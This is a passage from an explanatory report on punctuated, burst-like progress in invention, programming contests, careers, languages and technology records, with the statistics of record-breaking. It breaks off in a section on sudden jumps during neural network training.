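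In the simulation, people invent tools in three ways. A "lucky leap", such as the first fishing net, happens at random and doesn't depend on existing tools. After each leap, between 1 and 20 related tools become worth inventing, such as a weight to sink the net or a similar net for catching land animals. People can also combine a leap with earlier leaps to make new tools. Related tools and combinations are much easier to invent than leaps, so the population waits a long time for a leap and then quickly invents the tools it made possible.

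Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, give a formula for the expected number of tools. In terms of n, the number of leaps so far, it is

tools = n + Ln + ½un²

where L is the average number of related tools per leap and u is the share of combinations that turn out to be useful. The formula assumes that people find all the related tools and combinations at once and forget nothing. The table uses L = 10.5 and u = 0.2, values from the 2015 simulations.

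| Leaps so far | Related tools | Useful combinations | All tools | Tools added by the next leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 10 | 125 | about 14 (11%) |
| 100 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 2,150 | about 32 (1.5%) |
| 1,000 | 10,500 | 100,000 | 111,500 | about 212 (0.2%) |

Each burst adds more tools than the last but makes up a smaller share of the total, so the later bursts would be almost invisible on a logarithmic chart. But if a new leap can also combine with earlier combinations, and a fifth of those attempts work, each leap enlarges the stock of leaps and combinations by about 20 per cent, however large it already is. Growth is then exponential, and the steps remain visible on a logarithmic chart.

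In Kolodny and colleagues' model, chains of invention can produce bursts on their own, but only if people invent the related tools quickly. When the researchers slowed these follow-up inventions, the curve became smoother. They consider fast follow-up realistic, which seems fair for net weights but is still an assumption.

Tools can also disappear in bursts. If people forget how to make nets, they lose the net weights too. In most of the simulations with forgetting, losses eventually balance inventions and the number of tools levels off. The 2016 version adds rare inventions that raise that level. Farming can feed more people, who then invent more, and writing makes knowledge harder to lose. Without combinations, the level rises with the square of the population, so a farming method that increased the population by 40 per cent would nearly double the number of tools. Ordinary leaps produce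 small bursts of new tools, and the few that change the conditions for inventing produce much larger ones. Kolodny and colleagues conclude that a burst of new tools in the archaeological record does not necessarily mean that human biology had changed.

### Waiting for a missing part

An idea can also stall for decades because something it depends on does not exist yet. Suppose a machine works only if all five of its parts are good enough. Engineers could steadily improve four of them and still not have a working machine. If another industry then supplies a good enough fifth part, the machine suddenly becomes possible, even if that part had also been improving slowly.

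Waiting for a missing part looks the same from the outside as waiting for a lucky leap, but it is easier to forecast. Nobody can measure how close a lucky idea is, but engineers who know which part is missing, and how good it has to be, can track progress on it. They may still be wrong about what else is missing, since some requirements only become clear when someone tries to build the machine.

### Leaps and tweaks in programming contests

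Programming contests can provide a record of every failed attempt, which historians of invention rarely have. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests run by the software company MathWorks between 1998 and 2012. Each contest lasted a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so entries could always be improved. For most or all of the week, anyone could see the score of every earlier entry and copy its code. On average, the best solution scored 40 times better than the first.

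Only about 6 per cent of entries took the lead. The leading score changes only when an entry beats it, so it would have moved in steps whatever the contestants did. The code is better evidence that there were two kinds of advance. When the researchers compared each entry with the leader at the time, most were either very similar to it, which they called "tweaks", or very different, which they called "leaps". A tweak is an incremental refinement that improves part of the best existing solution, while a leap is close to a radical reset, which starts afresh.

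Among the entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1. On a scale that made the contests comparable, successful leaps improved the leading score by an average of 0.0033 and successful tweaks by 0.0003. For every leap, the 16 tweaks together added about 0.0048, so tweaks produced nearly 60 per cent of the total improvement.

Leaps were riskier, but on average they may have been worth trying. Across all entries there were only two or three tweaks for each leap, which means that a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely to take the lead. But a successful leap gained 11 times as much, so attempted leaps raised the record by more, on average, than attempted tweaks. This comparison leaves out writing time, which was probably longer for leaps. The gains from leaps had a standard deviation about five times their mean, so a few exceptional leaps probably account for much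 of the total.

Many leaps were only partly new. Successful leaps used code taken directly from an average of three earlier entries, compared with two for successful tweaks, and Miu and colleagues suggest that leaps often put old code to a new use. This supports the idea that recombination matters, but the contests had a fixed goal, so they could not test whether an invention opens up new uses.

Copying the leader made the entries more alike over time. The researchers warn that a group can refine a mediocre approach because a better one did not take the lead immediately and nobody developed it further. An evolving population stuck on a local peak has the same problem. In one contest, the group returned to an approach it had abandoned, which is easier for programmers than for a species because the old code is still available.

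The contests resemble punctuated equilibrium only loosely. Miu and colleagues doubt that the periods of tweaking count as stasis, since so much of the improvement happened then. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) later studied the same kind of contest and found that most progress came from people who switched between copying and innovating, rather than from those who nearly always did one or the other.

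### Can people improve a design without understanding it?

If people can refine a design without knowing why it works, refinement is more like natural selection than it might seem. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of an experiment on whether they can. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. Each participant had five tries, and the next person in a chain of five then received two of their settings and results.

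In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues published the original version, which took place in Lille. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres per hour, close to the maximum of about 154. Participants then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was about 4.5 out of 10 for both the first and the last people in the chains, so people's understanding apparently had not improved along with the wheels.

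In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This did not make the wheels improve any faster. A wheel's speed depends on both the distance of the weights from the hub and the position of the wheel's centre of mass, but most of the theories dealt with only one of these. People who received such a theory concentrated on wheels that fitted it.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team in Lyon suspected that the test had underestimated what people knew. Participants could answer that there was "no difference" between the two wheels, but this was always wrong, so someone who assumed that all three answers were equally common would lose about a third of the marks. The team removed that option, used a longer test, and found that understanding did improve along with speed.

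Högberg and colleagues ran the third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. The wheels got faster in much the same way, but the researchers doubt that the experiment can show how people were thinking, since it records only what they did. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin points out that learners "do not tinker at random", and that even the Lille students avoided changes that made the wheel worse in every respect.

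The experiment seems to show that people can improve a design without being able to fully explain why it works better, but it doesn't show that understanding makes no difference. It also provides little evidence about leaps, because nobody could replace the wheel with something else.

### Hot streaks in creative careers

Individual careers can have bursts too. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a run of unusually successful work, measured by auction prices, film ratings or the citations a paper received within ten years.

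They used software to sort each person's work into styles or topics, and measured how varied it was with the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

where pᵢ is the share of works in style i and n is the number of works. Six paintings in the same style give a score of 0, and six in different styles give 1. Three in each of two styles give 0.39. The painter Jackson Pollock scored 0.59 in the period before his famous "drip period", and 0.25 during it.

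Hot streaks were more likely than usual to begin when people switched from varied to focused work. The chance was 20.5 per cent higher for artists, 13.8 per cent higher for directors and 19.2 per cent higher for scientists than when the researchers picked the start of the streak at random. The chance was lower than usual when varied work did not lead to focused work, or when focused work did not follow varied work.

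Liu and colleagues suggest that variety helps people find a promising idea and focus helps them develop it, much like a leap followed by refinements. This is plausible, but the increases are modest, and success could also cause the focus, since a painter whose new style sells for high prices has good reason to keep using it. An experiment could separate the two explanations, which is hard to do with career records.

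### Do languages change in bursts when they split?

Languages are the closest cultural counterpart to the species in Eldredge and Gould's theory, because they also split into separate lineages. When a community breaks up, the groups' ways of speaking can diverge until they become different languages.

In 2008, Atkinson and colleagues tested whether this splitting speeds up change. They used family trees of the Indo-European, Bantu and Austronesian languages to check whether basic vocabulary had changed more along paths with more splits, the same test Pagel's group had applied to DNA. Dediu and Levinson (2012) report in *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* that Atkinson's team attributed between 9.5 and 33 per cent of vocabulary change to bursts at splits.

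Douglas and colleagues' 2025 estimate for Indo-European, 24 per cent, falls within that range. Their data covered 109 living and 52 ancient languages and 4,990 sets of related words, such as "creature" in English and *criatura* in Spanish. Only about one set in 700 changed at an average split, but these small bursts add up over hundreds of splits. Those include about 190 hidden splits that the model inferred, more than the number of languages in the data.

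The bursts may occur because people want to sound different from their neighbours. Pagel (2016), in *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages*, cites anthropologists' accounts of new groups that deliberately changed their language for this purpose. Another possible reason is that the founders of a new community happen to speak differently from the people they left. Researchers can't use the trees to distinguish these explanations.

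The evidence is weaker for grammar and sounds. Dediu and Levinson found a strong overall correlation between splits and change, enough to suggest that bursts explain about half of the change. But they used a simpler method than the 2008 study, which corrected for changes being easier to detect on parts of a tree with many splits. Their results also varied widely between language families, and in some families, languages with more splits in their past had changed less.

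Even by the highest estimate, two-thirds of vocabulary change happened during the long periods between language splits. Languages therefore provide evidence of bursts at splits, but not of stasis between them.

### How steady improvement can lead to sudden adoption

A new technology can take over suddenly even if it improves gradually. *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (Loch and Huberman, 1999) describes an old and a new technology that both improve in small steps. Like telephones, both also become more useful as more people have them. This creates two stable situations: nearly everyone uses the old technology, or nearly everyone uses the new one.

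Suppose the old technology starts with a performance of 10 and gains 1 a year, while the new one starts at 5 and gains 2 a year. Each also gets a bonus of up to 6 points, in proportion to its share of users. The new technology catches up after 5 years, when both are at 15. But everyone still uses the old one, so its total is 21 with the bonus, and someone who switched alone would lose 6 points. Switching alone becomes worthwhile only after 11 years. Each person who switches then reduces the old technology's bonus and increases the new one's, which makes switching more attractive for everyone else.

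A chart of users would show a long wait and then a sudden change, even though a chart of performance would show two straight lines. In the 1999 model, people are also uncertain how well each technology performs. If resistance to the new technology is low, they can switch before it catches up with the old one. If resistance is high, they switch later, and the better technology may never take over. A sudden rise in users is therefore poor evidence of a breakthrough.

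### Theories of scientific and industrial change

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described a pattern of stability and upheaval in science ten years before Eldredge and Gould's paper. In Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions that determines which questions they ask and what counts as an answer. Most of the time they do "normal science", solving puzzles within the paradigm. Results that do not fit gradually accumulate and can cause a crisis, which ends in a revolution if scientists adopt a new paradigm. Scientists keep producing new results during normal science, so knowledge changes even while the paradigm stays the same.

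Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman proposed a similar cycle for industry in 1990, based on the history of cement, glass and minicomputers. A technological discontinuity, meaning a major advance in a product or process, begins an "era of ferment" in which rival versions compete. This era usually ends when one "dominant design" becomes the standard, and companies then make small improvements until the next discontinuity. In these three industries, the dominant design was never the original version of the breakthrough or the most advanced version available. Studying the version that spreads may therefore teach us little about the leap that started the cycle.

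In 1991 Connie Gersick compared such theories and argued that a system stays stable because of its "deep structure", the basic choices about how it is organised and what it does to keep going. A revolution replaces these choices, which smaller changes leave intact. Gersick had earlier followed eight project teams with deadlines of between a week and six months. Each settled into one approach at its first meeting and replaced it about halfway to the deadline. These bursts of change were much more predictable than the arrival of a rare mutation, but only because the teams were tracking the time they had left.

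In a 2005 study of 14 technologies, including printers, monitors and computer memory, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. This is useful evidence against the single S-shaped curve that many managers expected, in which progress is slow, then fast, then slow again. It is weaker evidence about how engineers work, because the best product on sale can improve only when a company releases a better one, even if the company's laboratory makes progress every week.

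### The case for gradual invention

Critics of the idea of great leaps often point out that different people have repeatedly made the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. In many of them, if one discoverer had died young, another would apparently have made the discovery soon afterwards, so the earlier work it depended on must already have been done.

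The frequency of independent discoveries is a good argument against giving one person all the credit, but not against bursts. If an idea is waiting for a missing part, several people may complete it soon after the part becomes available. Independent discoveries are also common if success is mostly luck but many people try. If the number of people who independently make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 37 per cent one, and 26 per cent two or more. Of the discoveries made, about 42 per cent would have more than one discoverer.

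A better argument for gradualism is that a long history can look like a single event in hindsight. James Watt's steam engine is a good example, because the same facts support seeing it as a leap or as a gradual refinement.

In one reading, James Watt made a leap. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water to condense it. This cooled the cylinder on every stroke, and reheating it took a lot of coal. Engineers kept this basic design for half a century. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines needed far less coal, and a series of related inventions followed, including gears that let the engines turn factory machinery.

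In the other reading, Watt's idea was one step in a long process. He had it after repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, and it took another 11 years to put the first full-size engines into commercial use. One obstacle was that nobody could make a large cylinder accurately enough until the mid-1770s, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a new boring machine from his work on cannon. Meanwhile, John Smeaton had made Newcomen's design much more efficient by adjusting its proportions. Progress also continued after Watt's main patent expired in 1800. From 1811, mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly reports on their engines' performance, much as the programming contests published every score, and over the next few decades they made large gains by improving one another's designs.

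Watt's separate condenser was a leap in design, because there was no halfway stage between cooling the cylinder and not cooling it. It was also one of a long series of improvements that raised the fuel efficiency of steam engines. How long the leap took depends on whether it ends with the idea in 1765, the patent in 1769 or the first working engines in 1776.

### How invention differs from evolution

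Foresight lets inventors get past obstacles that would stop an evolving population. Watt expected his engine to be better eventually, so he could spend 11 years on it while it was still no use. Natural selection can't favour a mutation for what it might lead to later. Failure also does less harm to inventors. Kolodny and colleagues point out that a harmful mutation hurts the organism that carries it, while people can discard a useless tool.

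People can also search deliberately, by looking for a missing part, testing several designs at once or, like Gersick's teams, deciding it is time to change course. Foresight has limits, though. Contestants in the MathWorks competitions could all have tried something new, but most copied the leader because it was safer.

The biggest difference may be that ideas, unlike eyes or shells, can spread between lineages. The successful entries in the programming contests contained code originally written by an average of 19 contestants. This reverses part of Eldredge and Gould's theory, in which isolation allows something new to develop. *Greater than the sum of its parts*, which extends the toolkit model to several populations, suggests that more contact between them can cause a large burst of new tools. Isolation may still help people develop an unusual approach without copying the leader, but they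 need contact to combine it with what others have found.

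## The statistics of record-breaking advances

The best result so far on a task improves in steps, whatever process produces the results. The number of records and the waits between them can still be evidence about how people innovate, if they differ from what luck would produce. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) makes this comparison for 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks.

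### What luck alone would produce

Suppose every attempt at a task is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The hundredth attempt is then as likely as any of the other 99 to be the best so far, so its chance of setting a record is 1 in 100. The chance at attempt n is 1/n, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

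1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

A series of 10,000 independent draws produces about 9.8 records on average. In a long series of such draws, the longest-standing record lasts for about 62 per cent of the series on average, as Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr explain in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017). Luck alone may therefore explain why a result stands for most of a task's history.

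Under independent draws, the time since the last record doesn't help to predict the next one. *Records in a changing world* (Krug, 2007) describes an asymmetry between past and future records. If the latest record came at attempt 1,000, the one before it came at about attempt 500 on average. But the average wait for the next record is infinite, because very long waits are just common enough to push the average up without limit. The median wait is about 1,000 further attempts.

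At the other extreme, each attempt might have the same chance of setting a record, for instance because everyone builds on the current best and improvements never get harder to find. A 1 per cent chance would produce about 100 records in 10,000 attempts and 10,000 in a million.

### Three regularities in nine fields

Yin and Wang's data come from science, online contests, motor racing and the laboratory. The data include the MathWorks programming contests and two of the wheel experiments described in the previous section.

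| Field | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Kaggle data science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| TopCoder data science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| MathWorks programming contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
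| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Yin and Wang take a point n attempts into a task and count the records so far (S), the attempts since the last record (Q) and the further attempts until the next one (W). If attempts 1, 4, 5 and 20 set records, then after 12 attempts S is 3, Q is 7 and W is 8. Three patterns appeared in all nine fields.

Waits between records are heavy-tailed: very long ones are far more common than they would be if records came at a constant rate. At a constant rate, only about 1 wait in 22,000 would be more than ten times the average. In the data, the probability of a wait of length w falls roughly as a power of w, with an exponent between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 2, waits of at least 10w are about a tenth as common as waits of at least w. Most attempts therefore fall within a few long periods of stasis.

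New records become harder to set as attempts accumulate, but not as quickly as they would if attempts were independent draws. The number of records grows less than proportionally with the number of attempts, but faster than the logarithm of that number, which is the rate expected from independent draws.

Finally, records tend to follow soon after other records, and the longer a task has gone without one, the longer the next tends to take. As a result, tasks in the same field end up with very different numbers of records. With independent draws, the variance of the count can't exceed its average, so if tasks averaged 100 records, most would have between about 80 and 120. In the data, the variance grows roughly with the square of the average, so the typical spread is comparable to the average.

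Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain part of this last pattern. Suppose each attempt at an easy task has a fixed 10 per cent chance of setting a record, and each attempt at a hard task a fixed 1 per cent chance. There would be no real bursts, but the two kinds of task would have very different counts of records, and a long time since the last record would suggest that a task is one of the hard ones. The distinction may not matter much for forecasting a single task, since a long stall suggests a lower chance of a new record in either case, but it does matter for explaining the stall.

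The AI data are also thin. After 27 independent draws, chance alone would produce about four records on average, and with so few it is hard to tell one law of growth from another. The data come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results, so they omit unpublished attempts. It is encouraging that AI fits the general pattern, but most of the study's statistical strength comes from other data, with about 85 per cent of all attempts coming from Kaggle.

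### A model of resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain the three patterns with a model in which people innovate in two ways. A solution consists of many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. With some fixed probability, an attempt is a radical reset, which draws new random scores for all the components. Otherwise it is an incremental refinement, which takes the best solution so far and redraws the score of one component. If the new score is higher, the solution sets a record and refinement moves on to the next component. Otherwise the old score stays and the next refinement tries the same component again.

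For example, a solution whose four equally weighted components score 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 has an average score of 0.55. Refinement begins with the first component. New versions scoring 0.4 and 0.2 fail, but a third scores 0.9, which raises the average to 0.625 and sets a record. Refinement then moves to the second component, whose score of 0.3 should be easy to beat. A reset would replace all four scores at once and set a record only if the new average were above 0.625.

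This process produces bursts because each success provides a new component to refine. That component's existing version was a random draw, so the first attempt to improve it has a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding. If the first attempt fails, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, then 1 in 4, and so on. A long run of failures means the existing version is probably very good, so the next attempt will probably fail too.

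The same chances determine how fast records accumulate. The probability that a component needs more than k attempts is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1)

The average of these waits is infinite, but no wait within a series of n attempts can be longer than n. Cut off at that length, the average is about ln n, so n refinements produce about n/ln n records. If a share p of all attempts are refinements, Yin and Wang's formula for the expected number of records is

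S ≈ p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n

With 10,000 attempts, n/ln n is about 1,090. If half the attempts are resets, the formula gives about 550 records, nearly all from refinements.

The table compares this model with three simpler processes. One is the random walk that palaeontologists fit to fossil series, with each attempt counted as one step. The figures for Yin and Wang's model leave out constants such as p, so the growth from one column to the next is more informative than the size of either number.

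| Process | Records in 10,000 attempts | Records in 1 million attempts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 9.8 | 14.4 | 1.5 times |
| Random walk | 113 | 1,128 | 10 times |
| Yin and Wang's model | 1,090 | 72,400 | 67 times |
| Constant 1 per cent chance | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |

A random walk, which has no distinction between resets and refinements, can also show at least the broad form of all three patterns. Majumdar and Ziff (2008), in *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, proved that its record count grows with the square root of the number of attempts, which is faster than logarithmic growth but slower than linear growth. The spread of the count is comparable to its average, and the longest-standing record lasts for about 63 per cent of the series. Krug describes how independent attempts can also produce intermediate growth if they become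 more varied over time. In Krug's simulations, however, the variance was smaller than the average count, so the third pattern counts against that explanation.

The three patterns also provide little evidence that resets matter. Yin and Wang emphasise that their main results hold for any share of refinements above zero, even when every attempt is a refinement. They present this as a strength, since it could explain why such different fields look alike. But it also means that record counts can't show how often people start afresh, or whether they need to. The tweaks and leaps in the MathWorks contest code are better evidence for two kinds of innovation.

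The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that the number of components is unlimited, so refinement never runs out of new ones. If a design had only ten components, and each received 1,000 attempts, they would produce only about 65 records in total, because the number of records for each component would grow logarithmically with the number of attempts. The model should therefore describe a field best while there are still neglected parts to improve.

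### How long until the next record?

In this model, the median further wait for a record is about as long as the wait so far. This follows from the same argument as the 1/n chance. Suppose Q attempts have passed since the last record, and w more are made. The best of all Q + w attempts at the current component is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it is among the first Q, meaning that all w new attempts fail, is therefore Q/(Q + w), which equals one half when w = Q.

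A reset could also set a record. Resets have been competing with one another since the start of the task, so the chance that none succeeds in the next w attempts is n/(n + w). The chance that the wait lasts at least w attempts is therefore about

n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

The proportions of resets and refinements cancel out. For example, if only half of all attempts are refinements, that halves the number of both past and future refinements, so the ratio between them stays the same.

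Suppose a task has had 10,000 attempts, and the last record came 100 attempts ago. The formula gives a median further wait of 98 attempts. The next record has a 10 per cent chance of coming within 11 attempts and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than about 820. The average wait is about 465 attempts, nearly five times the median, because a few waits are very long. If the record had instead stood for 5,000 attempts, the median further wait would be about 2,800. The rule therefore overestimates the wait when a record has lasted for much of the task's history.

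On this model, a field that has been stuck for a long time will probably wait longer for its next breakthrough than a field that has just had one. The range of possible waits is so wide, however, that the rule is more useful for setting a starting estimate than for predicting a date. Yin and Wang's evidence that waits are correlated supports the rule, but scoring forecasts made in advance would be a stricter test.

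The median further wait is different for other processes. For a random walk, it is about three times the time since the last record. For independent draws, it equals the total number of attempts so far, however recent the last record is. With a constant 1 per cent chance of a record on each attempt, it is always 69 attempts. A forecaster who uses the simple rule is therefore assuming that progress works in a particular way.

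Similar rules describe how long things last. *Lindy's law* is the observation that the expected remaining life of things such as technologies increases with their age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if expected remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that something that has lasted Q years has a Q/(Q + w) chance of lasting at least w more years, the same expression as for refinements.

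*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises Gott's rule for ignoring what we know about typical lifetimes. Gott was 46.3 years old in May 1993, and the rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139. The same objection applies to records. If a contest closes tomorrow, or the best score is already 99.9 per cent, that information should outweigh the rule.

### Open contests and the advantage of record holders

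If refinements produce most records, hiding the best solution should make records less frequent, because people can't refine what they can't see. In the earlier MathWorks contests, everyone could see every solution from the start, while some later ones kept solutions hidden for the first two days. Yin and Wang found that the open periods had about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones over the same length of time.

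This difference is some of the best evidence for the model, because there is no reason to expect it from a random walk. MathWorks didn't assign contests to the two formats at random, so the comparison is not a full experiment. Yin and Wang also compared the open and closed periods of the same contests and found that records were set faster once the solutions were visible. But 2.3 times as many records does not mean 2.3 times as much improvement, because contestants who can copy the leader can also take the lead with a trivial change. Openness might increase the number of records partly by making each improvement smaller.

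The model also implies that the current record holder has an advantage when solutions are secret, because the holder can refine the best solution while everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. After n attempts, the holder's chance of setting another record falls as 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls much faster, as 1/n. Ignoring constants, the holder's chance is about 22 times everyone else's after 100 attempts and more than 1,000 times after 10,000.

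In closed data science contests, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for others fell roughly as 1/n. Access to the best solution could plausibly explain this difference, but so could skill. Record holders are likely to be better than average at the task, and would probably set more records even if everyone could see their code. This objection applies less to the comparison between open and closed periods, which doesn't sort people by their past success.

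Yin and Wang suggest that the same mechanism operates in AI, where some organisations publish their models and others keep them secret. They expect records to accumulate faster in open systems, and secrecy to favour whoever is already ahead. But their contests kept the task and scoring fixed, and AI companies also differ in money, data and computing power, which could matter more than access to the best existing model.

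### Attempts are not years

All of these results count time in attempts. A calendar can give a different picture, because the number of attempts per year may change. Krug shows that if attempts are independent draws and their yearly number grows by a factor a, the chance that a given year brings a record approaches

(a − 1)/a

If the number of attempts doubles every year, half of all years will include a new record, indefinitely. Each attempt is less likely to set a record than the one before, but the growing number of attempts makes up for it.

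The rule of thumb changes in the same way. If attempts double every year and a record has stood for two years, it would take only about ten more months to repeat the number of attempts made in that time. However long the record had stood, the predicted wait would never be more than a year. If people instead lose interest in a task and attempts become rarer, the wait in years could be much longer than the rule suggests.

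This may help to explain why studies based on dates find less dramatic waits. In *On the Records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) collected 171 series of records from sport, games, technology and laboratory evolution. For about two-thirds of the series, they could not rule out a constant chance of a new record per unit of time. Records in technology tended to arrive faster as time went on. The test is weak for the shorter series, which had as few as ten records, so failing to rule out a constant rate does not show that the rate was constant.

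*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) also uses calendar time. Its data cover 1,739,040 electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. M'Hamdi and Jeong selected 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and defined each year's frontier as the top 1 per cent mark among that year's products. The record is the best frontier value so far. They counted a substantial advance when the record improved by more than about 26 per cent from one observed year to the next, and grouped advances in consecutive years into episodes.

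Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This initially appears to be strong evidence for short bursts.

However, rare events usually occur one at a time even when they are random. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider sample of 204 capabilities, about 11 per cent of the yearly observations contained an advance. If advances came at random at that rate, about 89 per cent of episodes would last a single year. The comparison is rough because the 29 selected capabilities may have had a higher rate, but it does not suggest that the observed 77.8 per cent is unusually high. The 79.3 per cent figure also depends partly on the choice of periods, because each begins with a year of large gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge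 that they would need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events to establish a mechanism.

Their forecasting test is more informative. They predicted whether each of the 204 capabilities would advance in a given year, using only earlier data. One model used four measures of the capability's own history, including recent improvement and the time since the last advance. Another added 20 market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products on sale.

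The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by the chance that it would rank a year with an advance above a year without one. Adding the indicators lowered this chance by about 4 percentage points on average, and lowered it in 15 of the 19 test years. The model with the indicators was also overconfident. When it gave a probability between 30 and 40 per cent, an advance followed only 10 per cent of the time.

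This shows that detailed information about a market need not predict advances better than a simple record of past progress. Advances may still be predictable, because the data contained no prices or sales figures and the models had few advances to learn from, with only four in one of the test years.

The component data give only weak support to the idea that a stall makes further stalling more likely. The chance of an advance seemed to fall as more years passed since the last one, but the evidence for this disappeared when M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. They did not intend this as a test of Yin and Wang's result, which concerns attempts rather than years, but their finding is a reason not to apply the rule of thumb directly to elapsed time.

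### Counting records ignores their size

What counts as an advance also depends on the threshold researchers choose. By M'Hamdi and Jeong's definition, a component that improved by 25 per cent every year would never have a substantial advance, while one that improved by 27 per cent every year would have a single unbroken episode. For the 29 selected capabilities, the share of episodes that lasted one year stayed between 72.4 and 82.8 per cent for thresholds from about a 12 per cent improvement to a doubling. When the threshold was an improvement by a factor of about two and a half, all 18 remaining episodes lasted one year.

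Yin and Wang use no threshold, so the smallest improvement counts as much as the largest, and a field with a thousand trivial records looks the same in their results as one with a thousand important ones. Records also leave out changes among performances that fall short of the record. Berdahl and colleagues found that the course record for the New York City Marathon fell by 15 per cent in its first five years and by only another 5 per cent over the next 40. Over those 40 years, the gap between the winners and the rest of the top 100 changed considerably.

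Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied how much each new record improves on the last. They began with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible, because some games have more than 50 successive records. The improvements shrank in a regular way, and by the paper's fitted formula the eighth is typically about a fifteenth as large as the first.

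They then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. Gains shrank there too, but more slowly. The eighth improvement was typically about 30 per cent as large as the first, on a scale that gives more weight to differences near a perfect score. If records keep arriving but each adds less, counting them will overstate the pace of later progress.

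Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements on these benchmarks were unlikely but possible. No benchmark in their data had more than 13 improvements, so a jump that happens once in a hundred records would be missing from most individual histories. Even in speedrunning, only a few of the 25 longer histories contained a clear break from slow to fast progress, and none seemed to contain two. Erdil and Sevilla left these breaks out of their model because there were too few to test any theory of when they happen.

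## Sudden changes while a neural network is trained

Training a single neural network is a more continuous process than setting benchmark records, because a program adjusts the network in many tiny steps. Performance often improves gradually, but some networks show no visible progress on a task for thousands of steps and then learn it quickly. Researchers can save copies of a network throughout training and examine them, so they can see much more of what precedes a jump than palaeontologists can see in fossils.

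### How gradient descent works

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Together, these rates of change make up the gradient. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more examples. This method is called gradient descent, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments.

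Suppose a network has one weight, w, whose best value is 3, and the loss is ½(3 − w)². With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes w from 0 to 0.3, the second to 0.57 and the third to about 0.81. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so progress is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

### Why small steps can make a staircase

Plateaus can appear in networks with as few as two layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this for linear networks, which only multiply and add. Such a network learns patterns that link inputs to outputs. Each pattern has a strength, s, in the training data. In data about living things, for example, the difference between animals and plants might be a strong pattern and the difference between two kinds of finch a weak one.

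In the simplest case, each pattern depends on one weight in each layer, p and q. The network's own version of the pattern has strength a = pq, and the loss is ½(s − pq)². Gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

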